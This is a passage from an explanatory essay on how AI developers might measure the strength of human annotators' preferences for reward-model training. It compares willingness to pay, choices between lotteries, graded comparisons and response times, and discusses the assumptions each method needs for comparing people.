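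The method also assumes that each pound matters equally, so that an improvement someone would pay £500 for is 100 times as valuable as one they would pay £5 for. But if each extra pound matters less the more a person has, losing £500 hurts more than 100 times as much as losing £5. For someone with £1,000 and logarithmic utility, it hurts 138 times as much. People also can't offer more than they have, so payments may understate the most important differences, such as the difference between a safe dose and a fatal one.

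Wealth also affects comparisons between people. With logarithmic utility, someone with ten times as much money would pay ten times as much for the same gain. To reduce this effect, the researchers divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless. But the theorem requires the same number for all prompts, and here each annotator gets a different one. If Ann values improvements in style at £1, £2 and £3, and Bob values medical corrections at £100, £200 and £300, their rescaled amounts are identical. The division removes differences in wealth, but also differences in how much people care and in how important their prompts were.

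Assigning prompts at random would reduce the last problem. Having several people value the same improvements would also help, but each pair in the training data came from one annotator. On a small separate set, annotators agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

### Choices between lotteries

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another way to measure strength, but they leave this to future work. An annotator could choose between correcting the spelling on one prompt for sure and a 10% chance of correcting the dose on another. If she becomes indifferent when the chance is raised to 20%, correcting the dose is worth five times as much to her as correcting the spelling. Because each choice involves both prompts, the values of the two corrections are in the same unit.

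This method doesn't require money to have constant value, and annotators only have to choose between two options. But they have to understand probabilities, and small ones would be the hardest. If correcting the dose were worth 10,000 times as much as correcting the spelling, an annotator would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from a chance of 1 in 1,000.

### Are comparisons more reliable?

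Developers have long preferred comparisons to scores because people find comparisons easier and because different people use rating scales differently. Some of the evidence supports this preference. The same annotator can give the same response very different ratings, and Chittepu and colleagues cite studies in which people's comparative judgments were more reliable than their ratings.

Grading comparisons makes them less reliable. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators' agreement about the direction and strength of preferences was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs with conflicting or balanced labels. That is higher than the 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings, but this filtering was bound to raise agreement. The ratings still trained a reward model as good as one trained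 on graded comparisons, so noise in the ratings did little harm when annotators were careful.

Noisy numbers can also be more informative than reliable choices. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 5, and people's estimates of it are off by 5 on average, in either direction. The mean of 100 independent estimates would typically be off by about half a point. If the same 100 people only chose between the responses, then under the Bradley-Terry model there would be a 51% chance that they all chose the better one. In that case, a gap of 10 would fit the data even better than a gap of 5. But averaging doesn't help if everyone exaggerates the same kinds of difference.

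The arguments for comparisons therefore count more against rating scales than against measuring the strength of preferences. Strength can be measured by asking people which of two preferences is stronger, or by having them choose between lotteries. Both methods keep the comparison format, which people find easier than rating, but no large study has tested either one with human annotators of chatbot responses.

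### Comparing strength between people

All these methods can in principle compare the strengths of one person's preferences, but grades and ranked response times give only the order of those strengths until a model assigns distances. To compare strengths between people, developers need a further assumption.

| Method | Assumption needed to compare people |
|---|---|
| Graded labels and ratings | Everyone means the same by each grade |
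| Response times | Everyone has the same decision threshold, after subtracting reading time |
| Willingness to pay | An extra pound is worth the same to everyone |
| Comparisons of comparisons | Developers choose a common unit, such as an equal range of utility for everyone |
| Choices between lotteries | Same as for comparisons of comparisons |

The last two methods cannot show whether one person cares more than another, because multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten would not change her answers. Developers can directly compare the numbers from grades, times and payments, but Ann may say "much better" because she cares more than Bob or because she uses the phrase more freely.

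Developers can avoid comparing one person's gain with another's loss if they only want to know how much one prompt matters relative to another and are willing to use a single set of priorities, as Whitfill and Slocum are. They have to decide how to make that comparison if they want to raise average utility among users who disagree, as in the example of students who need information about grants.
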